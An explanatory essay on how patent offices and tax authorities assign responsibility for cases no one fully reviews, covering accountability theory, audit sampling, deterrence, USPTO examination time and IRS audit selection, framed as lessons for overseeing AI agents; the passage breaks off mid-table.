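# Who is responsible when no one reads everything: lessons from high-volume bureaucracies for AI agents

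## The problem: more cases than anyone can read

Patent offices, tax authorities, securities regulators and military payment offices all handle very large numbers of cases. A case may be an application to grant or refuse, a return to accept or question, or a bill to pay. None of these offices has the staff to examine every case closely, but someone must answer for each one, because a mistake does harm whether or not an official had time to read the file. A US patent granted by mistake, for example, can keep competitors out of a market for up to twenty years.

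American agencies publish good figures on the scale of the problem. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office received about 527,000 new applications and had 8,944 examiners, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is about 59 new applications per examiner, each requiring a search through earlier patents and scientific journals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has just under 300 people to review the disclosures of more than 7,400 companies, as the SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) reported in *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processed 271.4 million returns and supplementary documents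 in fiscal 2025, almost 162.8 million of them individual income tax returns, according to figures the IRS (2026) published in June. Spending ten minutes on each individual return, enough to check the sums but not whether the reported income is true, would take 27 million hours, or a full working year for some 13,600 people.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments, to complete a task. Agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can review. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) quotes practitioners who already describe how hard it is for organisations to oversee every agent and its decisions. Agents therefore raise the same question as the tax office about who answers for an action that nobody looked at.

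### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" almost interchangeably. Suppose a plumbing firm sends a fitter to connect a washing machine, and overnight the joint leaks and ruins the ceiling of the flat below. The fitter has the responsibility, because getting the joint right was his task. He also has accountability, which means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. His manager can ask him what he did, and warn or dismiss him if the answer is poor. In many legal systems the firm has the liability, a legal duty to pay or suffer punishment for a loss or violation, so the neighbour can claim the cost of a new ceiling from it.

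Any of the three can exist without the others. If the manager never asks, the fitter is still responsible, but accountable to nobody. The firm may have to pay even though it trained and supervised him well.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that publishes its records is transparent, but publication alone does not make it accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the records. Giving orders in advance is a form of control, which is broader than accountability. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because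 ombudsmen in many countries get wrongs put right even though they cannot punish anyone.

Under this definition, officials in a high-volume office can be accountable for every case even if the forum, such as a parliament or an auditor, does not open them all. The forum must be able to open any case, and the official must then be able to explain it. An official who approved a file without reading it may be unable to do so, since he has no reasons of his own to give.

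### The problem of many hands

Finding the right official to ask is often difficult too. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is hard to hold any one person morally responsible for a government decision because so many people contribute to it in so many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers blame whoever is at the top, or everybody together, and Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility.

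Bovens describes four ways an accountability forum can decide whom to hold responsible. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without working out who did what. It can call the highest official, who takes the blame in public while the lower ranks settle matters internally. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which works for a small cabinet, but it would be absurd to make a statistician answer for secret accounts kept by the agency's director. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this by far the most morally adequate approach, but it requires establishing what each person did.

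Thompson's own proposal is to judge individuals. He holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) adds that one official can be morally more at fault than another without legally owing proportionately more compensation. Much of his later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) deals with excuses. Thompson rejects "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because each of the others could offer the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible.

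"I didn't know" is the most natural excuse when no one read the case, but Thompson sharply limits it. In his view, executives are responsible for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. By that standard, the head of an office who sets a pace too fast for careful reading does not escape blame by saying he never saw the bad file.

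Even so, Thompson concedes that individual blame has limits. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, investigators found many separate failures: managers had approved riskier pipes than company standards required, supervisors had ignored early warnings about equipment, and workers did not know at the time of the explosion who was in charge. Several government agencies shared the oversight, and none had overall authority. Thompson argues that all the individual faults added together still fall short of the harm. His remedy is to name overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation is structured and to change it or press for changes, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect that job. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson admits that these conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from friends in the organisation.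 He also recognises that the overseers may need oversight themselves. He offers his cases as sketches, which illustrate the remedy but do not test it.

Many people contributed to each of the disasters Thompson discusses. In a tax office, there are millions of small decisions, and almost nobody looks at any one of them. But many hands are still involved indirectly. Somebody wrote the rule that selects returns for audit, somebody set the number of auditors, and somebody signed the notice. Thompson allows for this when he extends responsibility to patterns of decisions and to an organisation's continuing practices. When a bad return gets through unread, whoever decided that returns of that sort could go unread should explain why.

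Legal scholars have begun to describe AI agents in the same terms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, finds that control and knowledge are so divided among those who develop, deploy and operate an agent that none of them has a complete view of the risks. It also finds that the third-party firms that supply an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts billions of agents and argues that the law must connect each one's actions to the humans most able to control it.

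### Four practices

Offices that cannot read everything rely on four practices, usually in some combination.

Triage means sorting cases by risk or importance so that reviewers can focus their limited attention on a few of them. Its purpose is to find errors. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a handbook for government evaluators, gives the example of an inventory in which 5% of the items are wrong. Checking 100 items at random will turn up about five errors, but an auditor who can tell beforehand which items are error-prone can find more by checking 100 of those instead. But the results apply only to the chosen cases. If 40 out of 100 suspicious returns prove false, the tax office still can't tell from them how many ordinary-looking returns are false.

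A random audit is a close check of cases picked by chance, so that the result supports a conclusion about all cases. It is useful for measuring errors but inefficient for finding them, since in the inventory example about 95 of the 100 checks go to items with nothing wrong. It also has a benefit GAO calls "preventive", because managers cannot guess which items the auditor will pick. No single sample can be best at finding errors, measuring them, covering the most valuable items and staying unpredictable all at once, so a well-designed audit programme often combines triage with random selection. GAO advises dividing the cases by value and likelihood of error, picking at random within each group, and weighting the results to estimate the whole.

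Under strict liability, a person is liable without proof of carelessness or intent. This deters errors by giving the person who would have to pay a reason to take care, and nobody has to reconstruct that person's state of mind afterwards. American officials who certify military payments work under a similar rule, and must repay an improper payment unless they obtain relief. But someone still has to discover the error before the official can be made to repay it.

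Signature delegation gives a named person authority to decide or certify in the name of an office or a superior. A senior patent examiner, for example, can issue decisions without a colleague's countersignature. Bovens describes a chain in which authority passes from voters to parliament, then to ministers, then to civil servants, while the duty to explain runs back up. A signature makes one person answerable at one link in that chain, but it does not prove that the person read what they signed. Tax law and administrative law have had to take positions on how much reading a signature should imply.

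### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of all cases contain an error, and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a sound case. The chance that all *n* do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1%, 100 random checks find at least one error 63% of the time, and 300 checks do so 95% of the time. If 300 random checks find no errors, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that at any higher rate, 300 checks would find no errors less than one time in twenty. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact upper limit for medical trials in which no patient is harmed. At 95% confidence it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% for 300 checks. They warn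 against taking a short clean record as proof of safety. For example, seven patients in a row without hearing loss show only that the rate of hearing loss is under 31%, with 90% confidence.

Once a pile of cases is large, its size hardly affects how many an auditor needs to check. An auditor learns as much about the error rate from 300 random checks of 162.8 million tax returns as from 300 of 100,000. (A small pile needs fewer checks. For 500 cases with a 1% error rate, GAO puts the number at 225.) This makes random audits very attractive to an office short of staff, but even a 1% error rate would mean more than 1.6 million bad returns out of 162.8 million. Rare errors also take far more checks to find. If one case in a thousand is wrong, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding an example, and it takes about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

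The formula also assumes that a checker recognises every bad case he looks at. If he notices only half of them, the effective *f* halves, and 300 clean checks put the true rate below 2% instead of 1%.

### When the threat of a penalty works

The condition for deterring a deliberate rule-breaker is just as short. Let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule, *p* the chance that the authority catches the offender, and *L* everything the offender then loses, including the gain itself if he has to hand it back. Breaking the rule stops paying when

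*p* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose a trader can save $1,000 in tax by not reporting some cash income, and the tax office catches one such omission in twenty. To deter her, the total loss if she is caught has to exceed $20,000, made up of the $1,000 in tax and more than $19,000 in penalties and other costs. If the office catches one in ten, the total has to exceed only $10,000. Higher penalties can therefore replace checks, and because a penalty costs the state less than an auditor, the state may be tempted to cut auditors and raise fines.

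This has limits. A trader who owns only $5,000 cannot lose $20,000, so raising the fine beyond what she owns does not deter her further. The condition also assumes that she weighs gains and losses evenly and knows the odds. Someone who dislikes risk is more easily deterred, and someone who has never heard of an audit may not be deterred at all. An honest mistake involves no gain to weigh against the penalty, so a penalty can prevent one only by making care worthwhile, as when an hour of double-checking costs less than the expected loss it removes.

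Triage complicates the calculation because *p* then differs from person to person. If a tax office audits only the returns that its risk score marks as suspicious, anyone who learns to make a return look ordinary faces a *p* close to zero, and hardly any penalty will deter them. Auditing a few returns at random keeps *p* above zero for everyone, but a very small *p* still requires a very large *L*, and most of the people audited at random will have done nothing wrong.

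## Patent examiners: limited hours and the right to sign alone

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) spends an average of about 20 hours deciding whether to grant a patent. It saves more time by letting experienced examiners issue decisions that no colleague has read.

### One application, from filing to signature

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a fishing lure. Her application describes the lure and sets out claims, which define what she wants to stop others from making or selling. A contractor classifies the application by technology, and it goes to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialise in one field. The unit's supervisor assigns it to an examiner, mostly at random and without assessing its merits.

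The examiner has to check four legal requirements. The lure must be the kind of thing the law allows patents on, it must be new, it must be more than an obvious step from earlier lures, and the application must describe it clearly. To judge novelty and obviousness, he searches the prior art (earlier patents, articles and other publications). Obviousness takes longest to judge. A single earlier document can prove that an invention is not new, but to prove that it is obvious, he usually has to find several documents that together cover it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

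An examiner's hours depend on the technology and his seniority. In GAO's example, one examiner gets 16.6 hours for a fishing lure application and 27.7 hours for one on satellite communications. A junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for the same lure, more than double what an examiner at the top of the scale gets. Those hours have to cover reading the application, searching, writing up the decision, dealing with the inventor's response and often interviewing her lawyer.

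USPTO holds examiners to these hours through credits called counts. The first decision letter, or first office action, earns 1.25 counts, and later steps earn at most 0.5 each. An examiner's target rises with his seniority and the hours he works. The weighting encourages him to be thorough at the start, but if the inventor rewrites her claims after a first rejection, he faces something close to a new application with little time left. One examiner told GAO that four hours, the allowance for a final rejection, is too short to re-examine a full set of rewritten claims. In USPTO's own surveys, examiners say that some applicants deliberately rewrite claims this way to force a grant. Officials offered a more innocent explanation, that applicants often do not know at first whether an invention will sell, and put off paying for careful claims until they do.

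In 2024, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. They said bonuses reward volume and speed, but nothing similar rewards quality. In most of the groups, examiners said they often do not complete a thorough search. They can ask a supervisor for more time, but one said asking was "a cardinal sin" in his unit. Some described colleagues who examine applications while on paid leave, because leave lowers their production target and the work still counts toward it. GAO did not measure how common this is.

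A junior examiner cannot sign the finished letter alone. He needs the signature of a colleague with signatory authority, the earned right to issue actions without another examiner's signature. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), by the law professors Frakes and Wasserman, describes how examiners earn it. When they reach GS-13 on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS), they can volunteer for a trial period in which reviewers check a larger share of their work for clear errors. Those who pass get partial signatory authority and can sign first office actions alone. A second trial period leads to GS-14 and full signatory authority, which covers every step, including the grant.

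The USPTO calls an examiner with full authority a primary examiner. *Actions Which Require the Attention of a Primary Examiner*, a section of its examination manual, lists 24 actions for which the primary examiner must be "personally responsible". They include granting a patent, issuing a final rejection, answering an appeal, reopening a closed case, and declaring an application abandoned because the reply was inadequate. An ordinary first rejection is not on the list, presumably because the applicant can still argue against it.

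Making the signer responsible is a simple answer to the problem of many hands. A junior examiner may do nearly all the work on an application, but the primary examiner who signs the grant is responsible for it. The signature doesn't show how closely he read the draft, and his own demanding output target gives him a reason to read quickly.

### Fewer hours, more patents

An examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the patent. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner has to grant it unless he can give a reason to reject it. A rejection also needs a careful written justification, while a grant needs almost none. Frakes and Wasserman therefore predicted that giving examiners less time per application would lead them to grant more patents, not just make more mistakes in both directions.

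They tested this by looking at promotions, because each one cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards that the USPTO had finished with by July 2012. They matched these to staff rosters obtained through freedom of information requests and followed some 9,000 examiners from grade to grade. They compared each examiner with his own earlier record, which removes the difference between strict and lenient examiners. Because supervisors assign applications more or less at random, a newly promoted examiner should not start receiving better ones.

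The USPTO granted 68% of the applications overall. The table shows the hours at each grade in a simple field and a complex one, and how much more often examiners granted patents than they had at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
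| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| GS-13, partial signatory authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| GS-14, full signatory authority | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which might change how they decide. When Frakes and Wasserman control for years in the office, the rise from GS-7 to GS-14 shrinks to 10.3 points but is still large.

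Senior examiners may also grant more because nobody countersigns their work, but the timing makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Of the 18.6-point rise, 14.8 points appear by the time an examiner first reaches GS-13, when a colleague still has to sign everything he issues. The two steps that bring signatory authority add only 3.8 points in total, and they also cut his hours. The loss of the second signature can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the rise, or a little over a third once the estimate controls for experience.

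The additional patents are not necessarily mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, which would mean that the additional patents are mostly mistakes. They also looked at inventions whose owners had applied in Europe and Japan too, where the patent offices apply similar requirements but spend more on each application. Both offices had accepted 44% of the inventions in this group that won US patents. The acceptance rate was 7 percentage points lower when the American examiner was at GS-14 than at GS-7, according to Frakes and Wasserman's slides on their later work. Examiners at GS-14 also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, a sign that they had searched less.

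In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth, if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7. They accept that experienced examiners work faster, but think the USPTO cuts their hours too steeply. They also found that examiners' grant rates drift back down the longer they stay at one grade. Examiners may be learning to work within the shorter hours, so Frakes and Wasserman suggest phasing in each cut over a year.

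USPTO increased examination time by about 9% on average in 2019. It reports that the number of decisions breaking patent law fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023. The drop fits the study, but GAO points out that USPTO never rigorously evaluated the effect of the added time, and the agency also changed its performance appraisals during the same period. Examiners still say they do not have enough time.

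### The case for rational ignorance

*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley 2001) uses rough estimates to argue that giving examiners more time per application may not be worth the money, even if short hours let bad patents through. Rational ignorance is an economist's term for choosing not to find something out because the answer would cost more than it is worth.

Lemley, a law professor, starts from the fact that patent owners rarely use their patents against competitors. At the time, the USPTO issued about 150,000 patents a year. At most about 2% led to a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2% reached trial. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying modest renewal fees. Nobody knew how many patents earned royalties, but Lemley guessed that about 5% were litigated or licensed for money. For the other 95%, he thought, it hardly mattered whether the patent was valid.

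More careful examination raises the cost of every application. Lemley considered doubling the examiner's time from 18 hours to 36. He assumed that the total cost of a new application, including lawyers' fees, would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, and that of a follow-up to an earlier application from $5,000 to $7,500. Even with 10% fewer applications, the yearly cost would rise from $4.33 billion to $5.85 billion.

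He then assumed that the extra hours would stop 10% of patents from issuing. Companies were spending about $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing, so 10% fewer patents would save them $262 million, but the extra hours would cost society almost six times that.

The last premise is that courts judge validity better in the few cases that matter. Lawyers and technical experts spend hundreds or thousands of hours examining whether a litigated patent is valid, and the company accused of infringement has a strong incentive to find any document the examiner missed. In cases that reached a final judgment on validity, courts held 46% of the patents invalid.

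Several of these numbers were guesses, so Lemley tried others. If owners licensed 15% of patents, at a higher cost each, the savings would still be $476 million. If the extra 18 hours caught every patent that a court would later have rejected, the savings would reach $1.21 billion, still less than the $1.52 billion cost. Doubling the hours might pay for itself if the law also barred anyone from challenging a patent once the USPTO issued it. But that would mean trusting a 36-hour examination over a full trial, and Lemley doubted that anyone would.

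Lemley also considered harms besides legal fees. The owner of a bad patent can demand a payment small enough that a company would rather pay than go to court. Lemley put the avoidable cost of these payments at no more than $443 million a year, assuming that the owners of 338 bad patents each collect from two companies, and that each company pays the $656,000 a lawsuit would have cost it. Added to the $262 million, this is still less than half the cost of the extra examination. Bad patents may also scare competitors out of a market. He had no figure for that, but thought the effect was small because companies seldom search for other people's patents, and many avoid reading them because a company that knowingly infringes can owe triple damages. He was more concerned about delay, as courts took an average of 8.6 years after a patent was issued to make a final ruling on it.

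Some applications still deserve a closer reading than others. Lemley saw merit in a system like Japan's, in which examiners look at an application only if the applicant asks them to, and nobody can enforce a patent without an examination. Examiners could then spend many more hours on the patents that matter. The applicant would do the sorting, and she probably knows better than the patent office whether her invention will be worth defending.

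### Redoing the sums

Lemley had to guess how many patents the extra hours would stop. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) used examiner promotions to estimate that number, redid his calculation, and reached the opposite conclusion.

This time they had 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017, and records of later lawsuits and of challenges before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO that can cancel a patent more cheaply than a court can. Applications handled by GS-14 examiners led to lawsuits 1.78 times as often as those handled by GS-7 examiners, and to trials before the board 3.55 times as often. Owners therefore go to court over patents that slip through a hurried examination, rather than mainly leaving them unused.

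| If examiners had twice as long | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents issued | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Lawyers' fees for applicants | Rise | Fall by $301 million |
| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Yearly savings | $262 million | $904 million |

The $660 million is the cost of employing examiners for about 7.7 million more hours a year. Lemley's cost figure differs mostly because he expected tougher examination to create more work for lawyers. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time exchange fewer rounds of letters with applicants, which saves $301 million. They add savings of $491 million on lawsuits and $112 million on challenges before the board, both discounted because they arrive years later.

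Without the savings on applicants' lawyers, the benefits come to $603 million, slightly less than the cost. The case for longer hours then depends on harms left out of the sum, such as higher prices and research that competitors abandon. In a 2018 summary for the patent-law blog Patently-O, Frakes and Wasserman argue that those harms strengthen the case. If the savings on lawyers are real, the result holds up fairly well, since even the lowest of their estimates for lawsuits would leave total benefits of about $700 million, just above the cost.

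Doubling everyone's hours is also a bigger change than any single promotion, but the estimate does not extrapolate far beyond the data. GS-14 examiners handle nearly 60% of cases, and doubling their average allowance would give them about 33 hours, not much more than the 29 hours GS-7 examiners already have.

A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell sided with them, saying that Lemley had found the right trade-offs but had only rough guesses for some of the numbers. USPTO officials told GAO that extra time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied with current quality. But applicants want patents, and that survey did not include the companies that bad patents shut out. *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), an article in the trade publication IPWatchdog, called the conclusion about examiners' time "seemingly innocuous"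 but attacked the premise that USPTO issues many bad patents. It said that this premise had done great damage to the American patent system.

A patent office could give more time to some examiners without giving it to all. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman studied only drug patents. They weighed what society would gain and lose if examiners had more time for "secondary" patents, which cover features of a medicine other than its active ingredient.

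Lemley's argument works only if somebody can correct an examiner's mistake later. He says it is weaker if courts defer to the examiner instead of reviewing the patent afresh. When he wrote, a company challenging a patent needed "clear and convincing" evidence, and jurors tended to believe that examiners spend far longer on each patent than they do. He wanted courts to decide on the balance of the evidence instead. Otherwise, courts defer to an examiner who read quickly because a court could review the patent later, and nobody reads the file properly.

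A later correction also needs an opponent with the money and motive to bring a case, which commercially important patents often have. GAO reports that challengers take fewer than 1% of patents to the board, and that about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal 2023 lost some or all of their claims. USPTO found that in most of these cases the examiner had never seen the prior art the challenger cited. The challengers had paid for the search that the examiner had no time to do, which is how Lemley thought the system should work. Because challengers choose their targets, the failure rate among those patents is a poor guide to the rest.

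### Who checks the examiners

For the patents that nobody challenges, the evidence has to come from inside USPTO, which checks its examiners' work in two main ways.

One is review by supervisors, who should each check at least two office actions per examiner every quarter, about 6% of what an examiner produces. USPTO does not require supervisors to choose these actions at random. One examiner told GAO that his supervisor lets him pick them, so he takes care to do those well. A supervisor who finds a clear error can also coach the examiner instead of counting the error in his score. Officials with experience of these reviews said they usually do this the first time or two that an examiner makes a particular mistake. That may be good management, but it means the scores leave out known errors. The scores also count several errors in the same office action as one.

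The formula for the score has a stranger flaw:

error rate = reviews that found a clear error ÷ all office actions the examiner issued that year

An average examiner issues about 140 office actions a year. If his supervisor reviews eight of them and finds a clear error in each, his error rate is 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7%, and he passes because the limit is 6.49%. Dividing by the eight reviewed actions would give 100%, but USPTO's formula in effect treats the 132 unreviewed actions as free of errors. He would fail only if the supervisor found clear errors in at least ten actions, and fewer than 20% of examiners had ten or more reviews in any year from fiscal 2021 to 2023.

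Fixing the formula would not be enough, because eight actions are too few to measure an examiner's error rate well. Even if the supervisor picked the eight at random and found nothing wrong, the examiner's true error rate could be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). With a sample this small, a supervisor can spot a very bad examiner but cannot tell a good one from a mediocre one. USPTO nevertheless rated about 84% of its examiners "outstanding" or "commendable" for quality in fiscal 2023. The Commerce Department, its parent, reserves those grades for unusually good work.

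In October 2025, the USPTO began an extra supervisory review of senior examiners' first actions, which those examiners had earned the right to sign alone. It suspended the review in May 2026.

The other check is a truly random audit. The Office of Patent Quality Assurance, a separate unit within USPTO, reviews about 12,000 completed office actions a year, roughly 1% of the total. In fiscal 2023, it found that 84% complied with all four legal requirements. USPTO's annual performance report gives a separate figure for each requirement. These figures are higher, at 92 to 98%, because an action that fails one requirement usually passes the other three.

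With 12,000 random reviews, chance should shift the 84% by less than one percentage point either way. This makes it much better evidence about the office as a whole than anything the supervisors produce. But the sample includes little more than one review per examiner per year, which is far too few to assess individuals. To decide which examiners are doing well, USPTO relies on the supervisors' assessments, which are a poor measure of each person's work.

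The random audit also depends on the reviewers being right. Managers recheck some of their findings, and between October 2020 and May 2024 they reversed 41 for reasons other than technical slips. In 39 of the 41, they changed the finding from error to compliance, and for 30 they recorded no reason. These reversals barely affect the total, because there were more than 40,000 reviews. GAO's more serious concern is that managers rarely recheck reviews that found nothing wrong, so errors the reviewers missed stay hidden. The 84% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

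Supervisors do not always correct the errors that the patent office's quality reviewers find. *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination Quality Review Program*, an August 2025 report by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, covers continuing applications, which build on an inventor's earlier ones and make up almost a quarter of the total. Auditors took a statistical sample of 65 office actions from fiscal 2021 to 2023 in which the quality office had found an error. Supervisors had left the error uncorrected in 23 of them, or 35%, which implies about 1,040 uncorrected errors out of 2,938 across all such applications.

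Some of the 23 actions contained more than one mistake. In 15 instances the examiner had wrongly rejected a claim, which can cost applicants legal fees or lead them to give up protection they deserved. In 10 instances USPTO issued the patent even though its reviewers had said the examiner should have rejected a claim. Its computer system automatically holds back a grant that fails one of the four requirements, but staff told the auditors that any manager in the technology centre, the division where the examiner works, can lift the hold without fixing the problem. The centres seldom disputed the findings, but said that in some cases the applicant had since changed or dropped the claim, which resolved the error. Eleven of the 23 actions broke at least one of the four requirements, and in eight of those the centre had agreed with the reviewer but not corrected the mistake.

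Examiners may not have heard about their errors either. The centres could not show that supervisors had coached the examiner on 51 of the 65 sampled errors, which implies that evidence of coaching is missing for about 78% of all such errors. Supervisors may have talked to some examiners without writing it down. But an examiner who never learns of a mistake is likely to repeat it, and general training can take years to arrive. Four of the 51 were obviousness errors from fiscal 2021, and USPTO did not run agency-wide training on them until fiscal 2024.

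Directors in the technology centres told the auditors that supervisors were responsible for correcting errors and coaching examiners. USPTO had no agency-wide policy assigning them this work, and it did not require the centres to check whether supervisors were doing it.

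## Tax returns: risk scores, random audits and third-party reports

A patent examiner opens every application, but the IRS accepts most tax returns without an audit because the American income tax relies on self-assessment. Taxpayers calculate what they owe, pay it, and declare under penalty of perjury that the return is true. The return then stands unless the IRS challenges it, usually within three years. More than 95% of taxpayers use a paid preparer or guided software (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*), but they still sign the return and remain responsible for its contents.

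The IRS audits few tax returns. It closed 497,621 audits of individuals and businesses in fiscal 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual data book. By the end of that year it had examined 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, according to the website Big Ideas for Small Business, which cites the same data book. People with very high incomes are audited much more often. For 2021, the latest tax year generally too old for the IRS to reopen, it audited 0.9% of people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million and 6.6% of those with $10 million or more.

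The IRS had 20,098 people working on audits and tax collection at the end of fiscal 2023 and 27,217 a year later, after Congress provided extra money. By January 2026 it had 17,517, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reported that about a third of revenue agents, who examine the financial records of people and businesses, left in the cuts. In fiscal 2025 the IRS started about 307,000 audits of individuals, according to figures from the tax site Taxgirl (2026). That is 30% fewer than the year before, and fewer than one for every 500 individual returns it processed. Revenue from audits fell 35%, yet total tax receipts reached a record $5.3 trillion. Nearly all tax comes in without an audit, so any damage from having fewer auditors may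 take years to show.

### How the IRS chooses a return

Computers do much of the checking. Employers report each worker's wages to the IRS, and banks and other payers report interest, fees and similar income. The IRS matches these third-party reports against tax returns. If a taxpayer leaves out $3,000 of interest that her bank reported, the computer finds the gap and the IRS writes to her. The IRS closed 987,460 such cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits, and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax. The IRS also uses the reports to find people who filed no return, and prepares one for them.

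The average matching case brought in about $6,000, while the average audit ended with a recommendation of about $54,000. But an audit takes far more work, and the taxpayer can still contest the result.

Matching cannot detect unreported income that nobody else reports, such as a hairdresser's cash takings, or an invented business expense. To find returns with such errors, the IRS gives every individual return a discriminant function (DIF) score. A discriminant function is a formula that weights several measurements to tell two groups apart, in this case returns with and without a significant error. IRS statisticians fit a separate formula for each class of return, using the entries, the ratios between them and other combinations of them. A higher score means an audit is more likely to change the tax significantly. The score does not identify the suspicious entry or account for what the audit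 would cost.

According to the IRS's *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023), part of its staff manual, headquarters sets a minimum score for each class every year, and lower scores are less reliable. The IRS keeps the formulas secret because a taxpayer who knew them could write a false return with a low score.

Experienced examiners, called classifiers, then review the selected returns from the highest score down. They decide whether a return deserves an audit, which entries to question and what kind of auditor should do it. An audit group can still drop a return later. The IRS does not record the scores of the returns its staff discard, so it cannot tell whether this human screening removes the right ones. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's official watchdog, reported this gap in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation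 at the Strategic Level* (2019).

### Why some audits have to be random

The IRS fits the DIF formulas using a separate set of random audits, the National Research Program. Statisticians need accurate returns to compare with the false ones, so the IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023) treats an audit that changes nothing as just as important as one that finds a large error. Examiners must record every mistake, however small and whether it favours the taxpayer or the government, because one return in the sample can represent thousands.

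The programme divides taxpayers into 88 groups by income and type of return and samples the groups at different rates, which ranged from 1 in 65,005 to 1 in 202 for tax year 2019. A computer assigns each return a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the return if the number is no higher than its group's sampling rate.

Ordinary audits could not replace this sample. Suppose a tax office audits only restaurants, because restaurants hid income in the past. Every year it finds more restaurants hiding income, and a formula fitted to those results gives restaurants high scores again. If hairdressers start to hide twice as much, the office won't detect it, and the formula will keep rating them as safe. The office's success rate will still look excellent, because it covers only restaurants. Elzayn and colleagues call this by its statistical name, the selective labels problem.

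Random audits take a lot of staff time, though. In fiscal 2016, they took up 22% of the time that revenue agents who audit individuals and small businesses spent on individual returns. According to TIGTA, random audits yielded an average of $6,882, against $33,771 for returns that the IRS chose by DIF score or by various minor methods. The scored returns had bigger errors, but the two kinds of audit found something to correct almost equally often. Only 13% of the random audits and 12% of the DIF audits ended without any change. These rates are probably close partly because the random sample leans towards high incomes and its examiners record even trivial corrections.

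That year the agents completed 3,843 more random audits than planned and about 8,000 fewer scored and miscellaneous audits. TIGTA estimated that departures from the plan, including those in several smaller programmes, cost $262.5 million in lost assessments. It wanted managers to set goals for each kind of audit and correct course when they missed them. The IRS replied that its examination function does not control how the plan is carried out, but TIGTA disagreed. If the IRS were right, nobody would be responsible for the balance between random and targeted audits.

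### Do high scores find more tax?

In the same 2019 report, TIGTA checked whether the returns with the highest scores had brought in the most money. It took 3,430 individual returns that the IRS had received in 2015 and selected by DIF score, and divided each class of returns into four bands by score. In seven of the 11 classes, the top band did not have the highest average assessment.

The IRS objected that the period was too short, that four bands were the wrong way to divide the returns, and that TIGTA had left out tax compliance officers, who also audit returns. TIGTA repeated the test with about 41,000 returns divided into 20 bands. The top band did not rank first in nine of the 11 classes, or in seven after TIGTA limited the effect of extreme results.

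However, coming first out of 20 is a hard test, which a worthless score would pass in only about one class in 20. The averages are more informative, as these three classes show.

| Score band | Class A | Class C | Class D |
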